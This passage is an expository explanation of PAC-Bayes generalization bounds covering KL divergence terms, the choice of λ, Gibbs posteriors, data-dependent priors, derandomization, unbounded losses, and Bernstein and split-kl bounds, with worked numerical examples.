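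If ρ puts all its probability on one model $h$ from a list, then $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\ln(1/\pi(h))$, the same term as in the union bound. Spreading ρ over several models reduces the KL term. With 1,000 programs equally likely under π, putting all of ρ on one gives ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. If 100 of them behave almost identically, spreading ρ evenly over those 100 gives only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so the group counts roughly as one model with prior probability 1/10.

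For neural networks, a standard choice is normal noise of the same standard deviation σ on every weight, centred on the starting weights $w_0$ for π and on the trained weights $w$ for ρ. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If training moves the weights a total distance of 10 and σ is 0.1, the divergence is 100/0.02 = 5,000 nats. Moving 100,000 weights by about 0.03 each gives that distance.

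Doubling the noise cuts the divergence to 1,250 nats, but it usually raises $\hat L(\rho)$, because noisier weights fit the data worse. If training ends in a flat region, where the loss barely changes as the weights move, the developer can add a lot of noise without raising $\hat L(\rho)$ much. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to end up in such regions, which Alquier cites as an important reason why PAC-Bayes bounds can give useful numbers for neural networks.

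### Choosing λ

As for a fixed model, the best λ makes the two terms equal. It is $\lambda=\sqrt{8n(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))}/B$, which would make the bound

$$L(\rho)-\hat L(\rho)\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With KL = 5,000 nats, $n$ = 50,000, $B$ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{5{,}003/100{,}000}\approx 0.22$, compared with about 0.005 for a model fixed in advance. Since 5,000 nats is about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, the guarantee is about the same as for a model chosen from a list, fixed in advance, on which 900 bytes can identify any model.

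The proof fixes λ before the data is seen, but the best λ depends on the KL divergence, which depends on ρ and therefore on the data. Each value of λ has its own set of bad samples with probability at most δ, and these sets differ, so choosing λ after seeing the data repeats the mistake of treating a trained model as a fixed one. Guessing λ in advance can make the bound much looser. The best value here is about 44,700, and using the best value for a fixed model, about 1,095, where the KL term is zero, gives a limit of 4.6.

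For a list of models, the developer can fix a separate λ for each model in advance, because the best value depends only on $\pi(h)$, $n$, $B$ and δ. Van Erven shows that optimizing λ this way does not loosen the bound. This method does not work for posteriors over a continuum of models. The usual solution there is to fix a grid of $m$ values of λ beforehand, allow each a failure probability of $\delta/m$, and then use whichever value gives the smallest bound. This replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(m/\delta)$.

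The grid can be coarse, since a λ that is off by a factor $c$ multiplies the bound by only $(c+1/c)/2$. In the example, the best λ must lie between 1,095, its value when KL is zero, and 200,000, where the limit on the gap reaches 1. A grid of 55 values, each 10% above the one before, covers that range and always has a value within 5% of the best one. It adds ln 55 = 4 nats to the 5,003, and the mismatch raises the limit by at most another 0.1%, so the limit goes from 0.2237 to at most 0.2240. As Alquier notes, evenly spaced grids generally add a term that grows like ln $n$, while grids with a constant ratio between values add only something like ln ln $n$.

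### Where the bound came from, and its tighter relatives

The first result of this type was *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997). McAllester proved a bound for finite or countable sets of models in 1998 and extended it to general sets in 1999. The 1999 bound has no λ. In the version that Alquier gives, it is

$$L(\rho)-\hat L(\rho)\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\ln n+8}{2n-1}},$$

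which comes to 0.2245 in the example. The form with λ that the derivation above produces is essentially from a 2003 preprint by Olivier Catoni. The change of measure is older. Alquier credits it to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan for the general case. The link with description length predates PAC-Bayes as well: Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, trace the field back to Rissanen's principle of minimum description length.

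Hoeffding's lemma ignores how small the loss is, and the PAC-Bayes bound built on it inherits that weakness. Germain and colleagues (2009) generalized the argument. In place of λ times the gap, they put $n\,D(\hat L(h),L(h))$ into the exponential, where $D$ can be any convex function that compares the two losses. The same steps then bound $D(\hat L(\rho),L(\rho))$. Choosing $D=\mathrm{kl}$, the divergence between two coins that gave the tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality, recovers a bound by Langford and Seeger from 2001. With a refinement by Maurer (2004), for losses between 0 and 1, it reads

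$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(\rho)\,\|\,L(\rho)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound needs no λ and is much tighter when the empirical loss is small. The table gives the upper limit on the population loss, keeping KL = 5,000, $n$ = 50,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Empirical loss of ρ | Form with λ, using the grid | kl form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.224 | 0.095 |
| 0.03 | 0.254 | 0.171 |
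| 0.30 | 0.524 | 0.521 |

When the empirical loss is zero, the bound shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Alquier stresses that this matters for deep networks, which can often fit their training data perfectly. Catoni's 2007 monograph reaches similar rates with a bound that keeps λ. According to Alquier, later work suggests that, apart from the $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term in the kl form, no other choice of $D$ gives a tighter bound on average.

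### Training by minimizing the bound

The bound holds for every ρ at once, so a developer may search for the ρ that makes it smallest. For a fixed λ, this means minimizing $\hat L(\rho)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)/\lambda$. The answer is the *Gibbs posterior*,

$$\hat\rho_\lambda(h)\;\propto\;\pi(h)\,e^{-\lambda\hat L(h)}.$$

This follows from the change of measure. With $f=-\lambda\hat L$, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is an equality for exactly this ρ, so no other distribution does better. The Gibbs posterior reweights the prior towards models with low empirical loss, and λ sets how strongly. In the example with λ = 44,700 and $n$ = 50,000, one extra training error multiplies a model's weight by 0.41. A very small λ leaves the prior almost unchanged, and a very large one puts nearly all the weight on the models with the lowest empirical loss. For the log-loss, λ = $n$ gives the ordinary Bayesian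 posterior. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that a Gibbs posterior also minimizes the Langford–Seeger bound.

Here λ affects the model as well as the analysis. Alquier warns that if the bound is loose, the λ that minimizes it probably won't give good performance in practice.

Simeone and Romano point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for fine-tuning language models, minimizes an expression of the same form, with the pre-trained model as the prior and a negative reward as the loss. But its KL divergence compares distributions over the model's outputs, not its weights, so the similarity does not give a bound on the gap.

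Sampling from the Gibbs posterior of a large network is hard, so developers usually restrict ρ to normal noise around some weights and minimize the bound over the weights and the amount of noise. Dziugaite and Roy did this in 2017 for networks that classify handwritten digits, and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. A bound's value for the population loss of a particular trained model is called a *certificate*. Alquier reports that their certificates for the error rate were between 0.16 and 0.22, five to seven times the real error rate of about 0.03. Most of the improvement since then has come from better priors.

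### Learning the prior from part of the data

Rivasplata and colleagues describe a prior fixed without any data as essentially "a wild guess on how the posterior will look like". The simplest improvement is to split the sample. The developer trains on the first part, centres the prior on the resulting model, and applies the bound to the second part. Given the first part, the prior is a constant and the second part is still a fresh random sample, so the proof can still swap the average over the prior with the average over the sample. The posterior may depend on all the data, but the bound must use only the second part's size and empirical loss. Alquier traces the idea to a 2003 work by Seeger.

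Suppose the developer uses 25,000 of the 50,000 points to learn the prior, and the divergence then falls from 5,000 nats to 100. With the best λ, the limit on the gap falls from 0.224 to 0.045, even though only half the data is left to compute the bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) trained digit classifiers with priors learned this way and, according to Alquier, certified an error rate of at most 0.0279 when the test error was about 0.02.

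Critics object that nearly all the learning happens in the prior. If the posterior stays very close to it, the developer could skip the PAC-Bayes step and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the prior's weights, using the second part as a test set. In the example, that would give a limit of 0.008 instead of 0.045. The objection is sound with respect to the certificate. The PAC-Bayes version is worthwhile only if further training on the second part lowers the population loss by about 0.037, the difference between the two limits. Alquier accepts much of the criticism but still finds the results encouraging, because they show that very tight PAC-Bayes bounds are possible.

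Other methods let the prior depend on all of the data, at a price. Rivasplata and colleagues show that the basic inequality holds for any prior, data-dependent or not, provided someone can bound the exponential moment averaged over that prior. The usual assumptions (a prior independent of the data, a bounded loss, independent data points) only make that moment easy to bound. As an illustration they use a Gibbs distribution computed from the full sample, with weights proportional to $e^{-\gamma\hat L(h)}$, as the prior. If the posterior equals this prior, the KL term is zero and the bound for a loss between 0 and 1 becomes

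$$L(\rho)-\hat L(\rho)\le\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(2+\frac{4\gamma}{\sqrt n}+\ln\frac{1+\sqrt e}{\delta}\right).$$

With $n$ = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.045 for γ = 224 and 3.6 for γ = 44,700, the value that suited the earlier example. At γ = 224, one extra training error lowers a model's weight by less than half a percent, so the training data have little effect on the distribution.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018) proved that a prior may depend on the whole sample if it is differentially private, meaning that replacing one data point barely changes it. Van Erven notes that, for a given training method, the prior that minimizes the average bound is the average of the posteriors the method would produce over all possible samples. Computing that average requires knowing the data distribution, but learning a prior from half of the data is a practical way to approximate it.

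### From a random model to a single one

People who deploy a generative model normally use one set of weights, not a fresh random draw for every output. The PAC-Bayes bound can't be applied by taking ρ to be that single set of weights, because with a continuous prior the KL divergence is infinite. Frey and colleagues give an example in which changing the prior doesn't help. The learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution by the sample average, and the loss is the squared error, capped at 1. Any prior gives positive probability to at most countably many individual values, and the sample average almost surely equals none of them, so the standard bound is infinite even though the estimate is excellent. Their alternative bound, which adds up divergences computed on separate blocks of data, is finite but bounds only the gap averaged over samples. They also prove that it has no general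 counterpart that holds with high probability and shrinks at a comparable rate.

The most direct remedy is to draw one model from ρ and keep it. Rivasplata and colleagues, like Catoni before them, give a bound for this case. Applying the change of measure to each model separately, and Markov's inequality to the random pair of sample and drawn model, gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both,

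$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\le\frac{\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda B^2}{8n}.$$

The log-ratio replaces the KL divergence, which is its average. In the example where the weights moved a distance of 10 with noise of 0.1, the log-ratio for a random draw has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 100. A draw two standard deviations above the mean raises the bound only from 0.224 to 0.228 (with the best λ). The guarantee is weaker because the failure probability δ now also covers the randomness of the draw, and because the result holds for one training procedure fixed in advance, not for all posteriors at once.

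Clerico and colleagues (2022) applied this bound without adding noise after training. Alquier explains that their prior is the distribution of the random starting weights, and their posterior is the distribution of the weights that gradient descent reaches from that start. The only random draw is then the starting weights, which developers already draw at random.

For the log-loss, an upper bound on the average loss of the models in ρ also applies to their *mixture*, the model that averages their probabilities. Minus the logarithm is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the mixture's log-loss on any data point is at most the average log-loss of the models. This still isn't a guarantee for one set of weights, though, and computing the mixture's probabilities requires running many networks.

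The obvious single network is the one at the centre of the noise, with weights $\bar w$. By simple algebra,

$$\text{gap}(\bar w)=\text{gap}(\rho)+\big[\text{gap}(\bar w)-\text{gap}(\rho)\big],$$

where $\text{gap}(\rho)$ is the average gap that PAC-Bayes already bounds. The work lies in bounding the bracket for every possible $\bar w$ at once. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, do this by assuming that the loss and the network are smooth, so that a little noise in the weights changes the loss only a little and in a predictable way. Their bound on the bracket shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. It grows with the amount of noise and with measures of how sharply the network's outputs respond to changes in the weights.

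Less noise therefore makes the network at the centre more like its neighbours but raises the KL divergence. For example, a linear model might have one output, inputs of length at most 1, trained weights of length 10, and a loss between 0 and 1 whose slope changes by at most 1 per unit of output. If the prior is centred at zero with noise of 0.1 and $n$ is still 50,000, the KL is again 5,000 nats and the PAC-Bayes limit is 0.224. According to their theorem for bounded losses, extending this limit to the single model adds about 0.013.

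Earlier methods relied on the classification margin, the amount by which the score of the right class exceeds the next highest score. If noise in the weights never changes the outputs by more than a fraction of the margin, the classifier assigns the same labels with and without the noise. Such arguments do not carry over directly to general losses, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that gradient methods cannot train on a margin loss. Their bound applies to the loss that the developer trains on, provided it is smooth. Their numerical comparisons cover linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. They also test a training penalty built from the same smoothness measures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

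## What if the loss has no upper limit, or a very large one?

The bounds so far require a finite loss range $B$, and they loosen in proportion to it. The usual training losses of generative models have no finite range. The log-loss is infinite when a word occurs to which the model assigned probability zero, as in the two-word model. Squared error has no upper limit if the data have none. A model that always predicts 0 for a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average squared error of 1, but about one observation in 16,000 has a squared error above 16.

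Any bound on the gap requires some limit on large losses. Suppose a fixed model has a loss of 1,000,000 on one data point in 100,000 and a loss of 0 on all others. Its population loss is 10. A sample of 10,000 points misses all the high-loss points about 90% of the time, giving an empirical loss of 0. From such a sample, a developer cannot tell this model from one whose loss is always 0. A developer who wants a certificate therefore has to rule out rare, enormous losses by changing the loss, changing the model, or assuming that such losses do not occur.

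### Clipping the loss

The simplest change is to count every loss above some number $C$ as $C$. For a loss that is never negative, the clipped loss has a range of at most $C$, so all the earlier theorems apply to it. But the certificate then covers only the clipped loss. The population loss splits exactly into two parts,

$$L(h)=\mathbb{E}[\min(\ell,C)]+\mathbb{E}[\max(\ell-C,0)],$$

and the theorems bound only the first part. In the example with the rare loss of 1,000,000, clipping at 10 leaves a clipped population loss of 0.0001, while the other 9.9999 sits in the part without a bound.

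Clipping the log-loss at $C$ is equivalent to raising every probability below $e^{-C}$ to $e^{-C}$, after which the probabilities can add up to more than 1. The clipped log-loss may then not be the log-loss of any model, and the identity that splits population loss into entropy plus KL divergence no longer holds.

Clipping can also harm training. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, found that networks trained to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound can perform worse if the developer clips the loss first. One likely reason is that the clipped loss is flat above $C$, so the worst predictions provide no gradient for training to improve them. Some theorems on autoencoders apply to a reconstruction loss clipped in the same way.

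Another option is a loss that is bounded by nature. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the quadratic loss is the squared difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the predicted probability, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, compared the log-loss with a broad class of alternatives, namely smooth, convex losses that are lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. They proved that the excess log-loss, which is the KL divergence from the truth to the model, is at least a constant times the excess of any loss in this class. For the quadratic loss,

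$$\mathrm{KL}\ge(p-q)^2,$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the predicted one. A small excess log-loss therefore guarantees a small excess quadratic loss, but not the reverse. If an event happens one time in 10,000 and a model gives it probability zero, the excess quadratic loss is only 0.00000001, while the KL divergence is infinite.

### Mixing the prediction with a uniform one

For a language model, the developer can keep the log-loss and change the model. Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Suppose the developer replaces each predicted probability $p$ by

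$$(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

No token now has a probability below $\alpha/V$, so the loss on a token is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}257$ tokens, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ its loss per token is at most 18.9 bits, or 13.1 nats.

Unlike clipping, this smoothing produces a probability distribution, so the certificate covers the log-loss of a model that someone could run. Unlike the original model, however, the smoothed model at α = 0.1 would produce a uniformly random token one time in ten, and few developers would want to deploy it. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most $\log_2(1/(1-\alpha))$ bits, because the new probability is at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the original. It lowers the loss on tokens to which the original model gave less than uniform probability.

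A smaller α changes the model less but widens the loss range. The table shows both effects for a model fixed in advance, 10,000 independent documents and δ = 0.05, with the loss averaged over the tokens of each document. (The range is slightly below $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ because the smoothed model is never certain, so its lowest loss is above zero.)

| α | Largest rise in loss (bits) | Loss range B (bits) | Hoeffding's limit on the gap (bits) | Rise plus limit (bits) |
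|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.152 | 18.8 | 0.230 | 0.382 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 22.2 | 0.272 | 0.287 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 25.6 | 0.313 | 0.315 |

The total is smallest when α equals the factor that multiplies $B$ in the bound, which here is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ = 0.012. For a trained model, the factor also contains the KL divergence between posterior and prior. With a divergence of 5,000 nats and 50,000 data points, the factor is 0.224, so the best smoothing is much heavier. As with λ, the developer has to fix α in advance or choose it from a fixed grid.

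### Letting the range depend on the model

Some data have a limit by construction. If pixel values and the model's outputs both lie between 0 and 1, the squared error is at most 1 for each value and at most 3,072 when summed over the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image. Physical measurements and normally distributed noise have no such limit.

A weaker requirement is that each model's loss has a finite range, which may differ from model to model. Haddouche and colleagues (2021) introduced this "hypothesis-dependent range" condition into PAC-Bayes theory. For example, a linear model with one output, inputs of length at most 1 and weights $w$ has outputs between $-\|w\|$ and $\|w\|$. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of output, and the loss for an output of zero is the same for every data point, the model's loss range is at most $2\|w\|$. This bound grows with $\|w\|$, so it gives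 no common limit over all possible weights.

Hoeffding's lemma still applies to each model separately, with the model's own range $B(h)$. The PAC-Bayes proof changes only where it averages over the prior, because the right-hand side now differs between models. The result is

$$L(\rho)-\hat L(\rho)\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\,e^{\lambda^2B(h)^2/(8n)}\Big].$$

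*On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, 2015) states the condition in this averaged form and calls it a Hoeffding assumption. The assumption allows unbounded losses as long as the prior rarely draws models whose loss has a very large range.

For the linear model, suppose the prior on each of the $d$ weights is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average over the prior is then $(1-\lambda^2\sigma^2/n)^{-d/2}$, which is finite only if $\lambda<\sqrt n/\sigma$. For small λ, the bound behaves as though the loss range were $2\sigma\sqrt d$, twice the length of a typical weight vector drawn from the prior. With 10,000 weights and σ = 0.1, this range is 20. If trained weights of length 10 give a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and $n$ is 50,000, the best λ limits the gap to about 5.3, compared with 0.224 for a loss range of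 1.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues use the same argument for their bounds on single models. Their complexity term also grows with the square root of the dimension, which improves on the dependence in Haddouche and colleagues' bound. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) point out that Haddouche and colleagues' bound has another weakness, since it shrinks more slowly with $n$ than McAllester's bound for an ordinary bounded loss.

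Zhang and colleagues note that the log-loss satisfies the model-dependent condition only if both the inputs and the model are bounded. If the scores that a network converts into token probabilities all lie between $-a$ and $a$, the log-loss is at most $2a+\ln V$. For $a$ = 20 and GPT-2's vocabulary, this bound is 50.8 nats, almost four times the limit from smoothing with α = 0.1.

### Assuming that large losses are rare

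The proofs need only a limit on the exponential moment of the loss, so a theorist can assume such a limit directly. If the loss of every model is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter $\sigma^2$, then $\sigma^2$ takes the place of $B^2/4$, and the best λ gives

$$L(\rho)-\hat L(\rho)\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}.$$

A *sub-gamma* variable may have a heavier tail than a sub-Gaussian one. After subtracting its mean, its exponential moment is at most $\exp\big(\lambda^2v/(2(1-c\lambda))\big)$ for all positive λ below $1/c$, where $v$ and $c$ are constants. The square of a standard normal variable is sub-gamma with $v=c=2$ but not sub-Gaussian, because its exponential moment is infinite once λ reaches 1/2. An even weaker assumption is that the $p$-th moment of the loss, the average of $\ell^p$, is finite. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* gives the example of the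 log-normal distribution, whose moments are all finite although its exponential moment is infinite for every positive λ.

The exponential moment that matters for an upper bound on the population loss is the one of $L-\ell$, not of $\ell$. If losses are never negative, $L-\ell$ cannot exceed $L$, however large a single loss may be. This makes a finite second moment sufficient. For any $x\ge0$, $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, so

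$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(L-\ell)}\big]\le e^{\lambda L}\Big(1-\lambda L+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]\Big)\le e^{\lambda^2\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]/2}.$$

Rivasplata and colleagues put a bound of this kind through the PAC-Bayes argument. With $M$ the largest second moment of any candidate model, they obtain

$$L(\rho)-\hat L(\rho)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda M}{2n}.$$

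The model with the rare loss of 1,000,000 has a second moment of 10,000,000. With 10,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the best λ limits its gap to 77, which is true but far above the real gap of 10. If a developer estimated the second moment from a sample that had no points with the rare loss, they would get 0, and so a limit of 0 on the gap. The same missing points make the sample's average loss lower than the population loss.

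Clipping can be combined with a moment assumption, so that the developer gets a bound on the unclipped loss. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, develop this method, which comes from Alquier's doctoral thesis. If the $p$-th moment is at most $m$, the part of the loss above the clipping level satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\ell-C,0)]\le\frac{m}{(p-1)\,C^{p-1}}.$$

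A higher $C$ makes this part smaller but widens the range of the clipped loss. Setting $C=(mn)^{1/p}$ balances the two, and both terms then shrink like $n^{-(p-1)/p}$. That is $1/\sqrt n$ if only the second moment is finite, $n^{-3/4}$ with four moments, and close to $1/n$ with many. The fast rates come at a cost, because the bound also multiplies the empirical loss by a constant above 1. (The note's main version sets large losses to zero instead of to $C$. Its formula for the remainder then leaves out $C$ times the probability of exceeding $C$, but restoring that term does not change the rate.)

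The constants $\sigma^2$, $v$, $m$ and $M$ are properties of the unknown data distribution. A developer can verify a loss range by examining the model and the loss function, but no finite sample can verify a tail assumption. A certificate that uses one of these constants therefore guarantees its bound on the population loss only under an assumption, such as that the second moment is at most $M$.

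Estimating the constants from the data can be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues discuss a bound by Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019) that assumes only a finite second moment but contains the population value of that moment, averaged over the posterior. The training data do not give a reliable estimate of this average because the posterior depends on them. Zhang and colleagues' own bound uses a constant averaged over the prior instead, which is easier to estimate, but the result is still an estimate rather than a proven limit.

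Tail assumptions do not guarantee useful bounds either. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images by minimizing two published bounds, one for sub-Gaussian losses and one for losses with a bounded exponential moment. The bounds were 5.17 and 5.08 and hardly fell during training. Both were vacuous, because the untrained network already had a test loss of 2.30, the log-loss of assigning equal probability to all ten classes. Some theorems on diffusion models also rely on an unverified assumption that the denoising loss is sub-Gaussian.

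### When the range is finite but the losses vary little

Hoeffding's bound is loose when the losses vary much less than their range allows, as they did for the model with a 1% error rate. It is also loose for the smoothed language model with α = 0.1, whose loss has a range of 18.8 bits, though its average loss per token may differ by only about one bit between documents.

The binary-KL bound of Langford, Seeger and Maurer, which compares empirical and population loss as though they were the biases of two coins, takes account of the mean. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a short proof of the exponential moment behind it. Suppose every loss is 0 or 1. If the true error rate is $L$, the probability of exactly $k$ errors in $n$ trials is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n\|L)}$. Summing over all possible numbers of errors gives

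$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L\|L)}\big]=\sum_{k=0}^{n}P(k\text{ errors})\,e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n\|L)}\le\sum_{k=0}^{n}1=n+1.$$

This inequality replaces Hoeffding's lemma in the PAC-Bayes proof. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer lowered $n+1$ to $2\sqrt n$ and showed that the moment can be at least $\sqrt n$, so the new bound can be improved by at most a factor of 2.

For losses between 0 and 1, the proof uses another lemma by Maurer: among all such losses with a given mean $L$, the exponential moment is largest when the loss takes only the values 0 and 1. The binary-KL bound therefore allows for a variance of $L(1-L)$, the largest possible for that mean, while Hoeffding's lemma allows for 1/4. These are nearly equal when $L$ is close to 1/2, so the binary-KL bound loses its advantage there.

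The bound gives no explicit formula for the population loss, so the developer finds the limit numerically. Replacing the divergence with a simpler, smaller expression gives an explicit but looser bound. Alquier notes that the substitution that turned the KL form of Hoeffding's inequality into the usual form leads here to a bound of McAllester's type. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* derives a form that remains tight for small losses:

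$$L(\rho)\le\hat L(\rho)+K+\sqrt{2\hat L(\rho)K},\qquad K=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 5,000 nats and 50,000 data points, $K$ is 0.100. An empirical loss of 0.03 then gives an upper limit of 0.208. Solving the binary-KL bound numerically gives 0.171, and the bound with λ gives 0.254. The same work shows that the binary-KL bound is equivalent to a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ at once. The developer can therefore choose λ after seeing the data without using a grid, but this adds a term of about $\ln\sqrt n$ to the KL divergence.

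### Bernstein-type bounds

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the loss itself. Let $Z=L-\ell$, which has mean zero, and let $v$ be its variance. Expanding $e^{\lambda Z}$ as a power series leaves terms of the form $\lambda^k\,\mathbb{E}[Z^k]/k!$. Since $Z$ never exceeds $B$ in size, $\mathbb{E}[Z^k]\le vB^{k-2}$ for $k\ge2$. Also $k!\ge2\cdot3^{k-2}$, so the terms form a geometric series, and for $\lambda B<3$

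$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big]\le1+\frac{\lambda^2v}{2}\Big(1+\frac{\lambda B}{3}+\frac{\lambda^2B^2}{9}+\cdots\Big)\le\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda^2v}{2(1-\lambda B/3)}\Big).$$

In other words, $Z$ is sub-gamma, with its own variance as $v$ and with $c=B/3$. For a model fixed in advance, the Chernoff method then gives

$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{B\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

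The range now appears divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so with enough data it hardly matters.

The variance $v$ is again unknown, as *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) emphasizes, and a computable certificate needs an upper limit on it. Here the data can supply one, because a loss with a finite range has a variance that a sample cannot hide for long. Maurer and Pontil (2009) proved an *empirical Bernstein* inequality that uses the sample variance $s^2$ and assumes nothing beyond independent data and the finite range:

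$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

According to *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024), Tolstikhin and Seldin extended the idea to PAC-Bayes bounds in 2013, and Mhammedi and colleagues later improved the result.

Wu and Seldin (2022) adapted the binary-KL bound to losses that cluster in the middle of the range. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) states the resulting *split-kl* inequality for a loss in any interval. The developer fixes a threshold μ in advance and splits each loss into its excess above μ and its shortfall below μ. If most losses lie near μ, both parts average close to zero, where the binary-KL bound is tight. The developer then applies that bound to each part with half of δ and combines the results to bound the mean loss.

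The table compares these methods on two cases, both with a model fixed in advance, 10,000 data points and δ = 0.05. In the first, the earlier next-word model makes 100 errors. In the second, the smoothed language model's average loss per document is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 4 bits per token and a standard deviation of 1 bit. The threshold for split-kl is 0 in the first case and 4 bits in the second.

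| Method | Upper limit on the error rate (observed: 1%) | Limit on the gap in log-loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2.22% | 0.230 |
| Binary KL | 1.26% | 0.188 |
| Split-kl | 1.29% | 0.100 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.36% | 0.043 |

Apart from Hoeffding's inequality, the bounds rank in the opposite order for the log-loss than for errors of 0 or 1. When errors are 0 or 1, the mean determines the variance, so estimating the variance separately only loosens the bound. For the log-loss, the real variance is 1 square bit, but the binary-KL bound allows for a variance of about 57.

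### Which bound is tightest?

In recent comparisons, the best bound depends on the kind of loss and the amount of data. For losses between 0 and 1, earlier work had found that, apart from a logarithmic term, no other way of comparing empirical and population loss gives a tighter bound than the binary KL divergence. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) extends this result to other kinds of loss. For sub-Gaussian losses, for instance, the best choice is the squared difference divided by $2\sigma^2$. In the paper's numerical comparison for bounded losses, the binary KL gave the clearest improvement when the training loss was small and when the Hoeffding-type bound became vacuous.

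This optimality applies only to bounds built from the empirical loss, the KL divergence and the sample size. Split-kl and Bernstein bounds also use the spread of the losses, so they can be tighter without contradicting the theorem. Hellström and Guedj also report that Casado and colleagues (2024) showed the remaining term is at most logarithmic in $n$, and that nobody knows whether a constant could replace it. The answer matters mainly for small samples.

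Catoni's bound lacks the logarithmic term, but the developer has to fix its parameter in advance. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) reports that the binary-KL bound therefore usually gives better numbers in practice. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) counts the kl inequality among the tightest for losses with only two values. The paper describes the original split-kl as tight for losses with two or three values and loose otherwise, and extends the method to any finite number of values by breaking the loss into binary pieces. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* cites a still tighter bound by Jang and colleagues (2023), based on the mathematics of betting on coin flips, but notes that it is hard to interpret and gives little help in choosing a posterior.

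*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that variance-sensitive bounds can be substantially tighter than Hoeffding's when the variance is far below $B^2$. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmark results, compares the empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding bounds for a quantity between −1 and 1. The Bernstein bound was wider in every case with 50 data points, and with 100 it is narrower only if the sample variance is below about 0.048. The Bernstein interval is still conservative, since it contained the true value at least 99.98% of the time in the 36 simulated settings, against a target of 95%.

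A trained network can have the same problem as these small samples even with plenty of data. A PAC-Bayes bound adds the KL divergence to the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so the correction term depends on $n$ divided by their sum. This ratio is 10 with 50,000 examples and 5,000 nats, and 11 with 50 examples and no KL term at *CleanScore*'s confidence level. If a PAC-Bayes version of the empirical Bernstein inequality kept the constants of the fixed-model one, its range term alone would be about $0.23B$, more than the whole Hoeffding-type limit of $0.224B$. For such a network, using the variance helps only after a better prior or more data has reduced the KL divergence per example.

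## What has been proved for adversarial networks and variational autoencoders?

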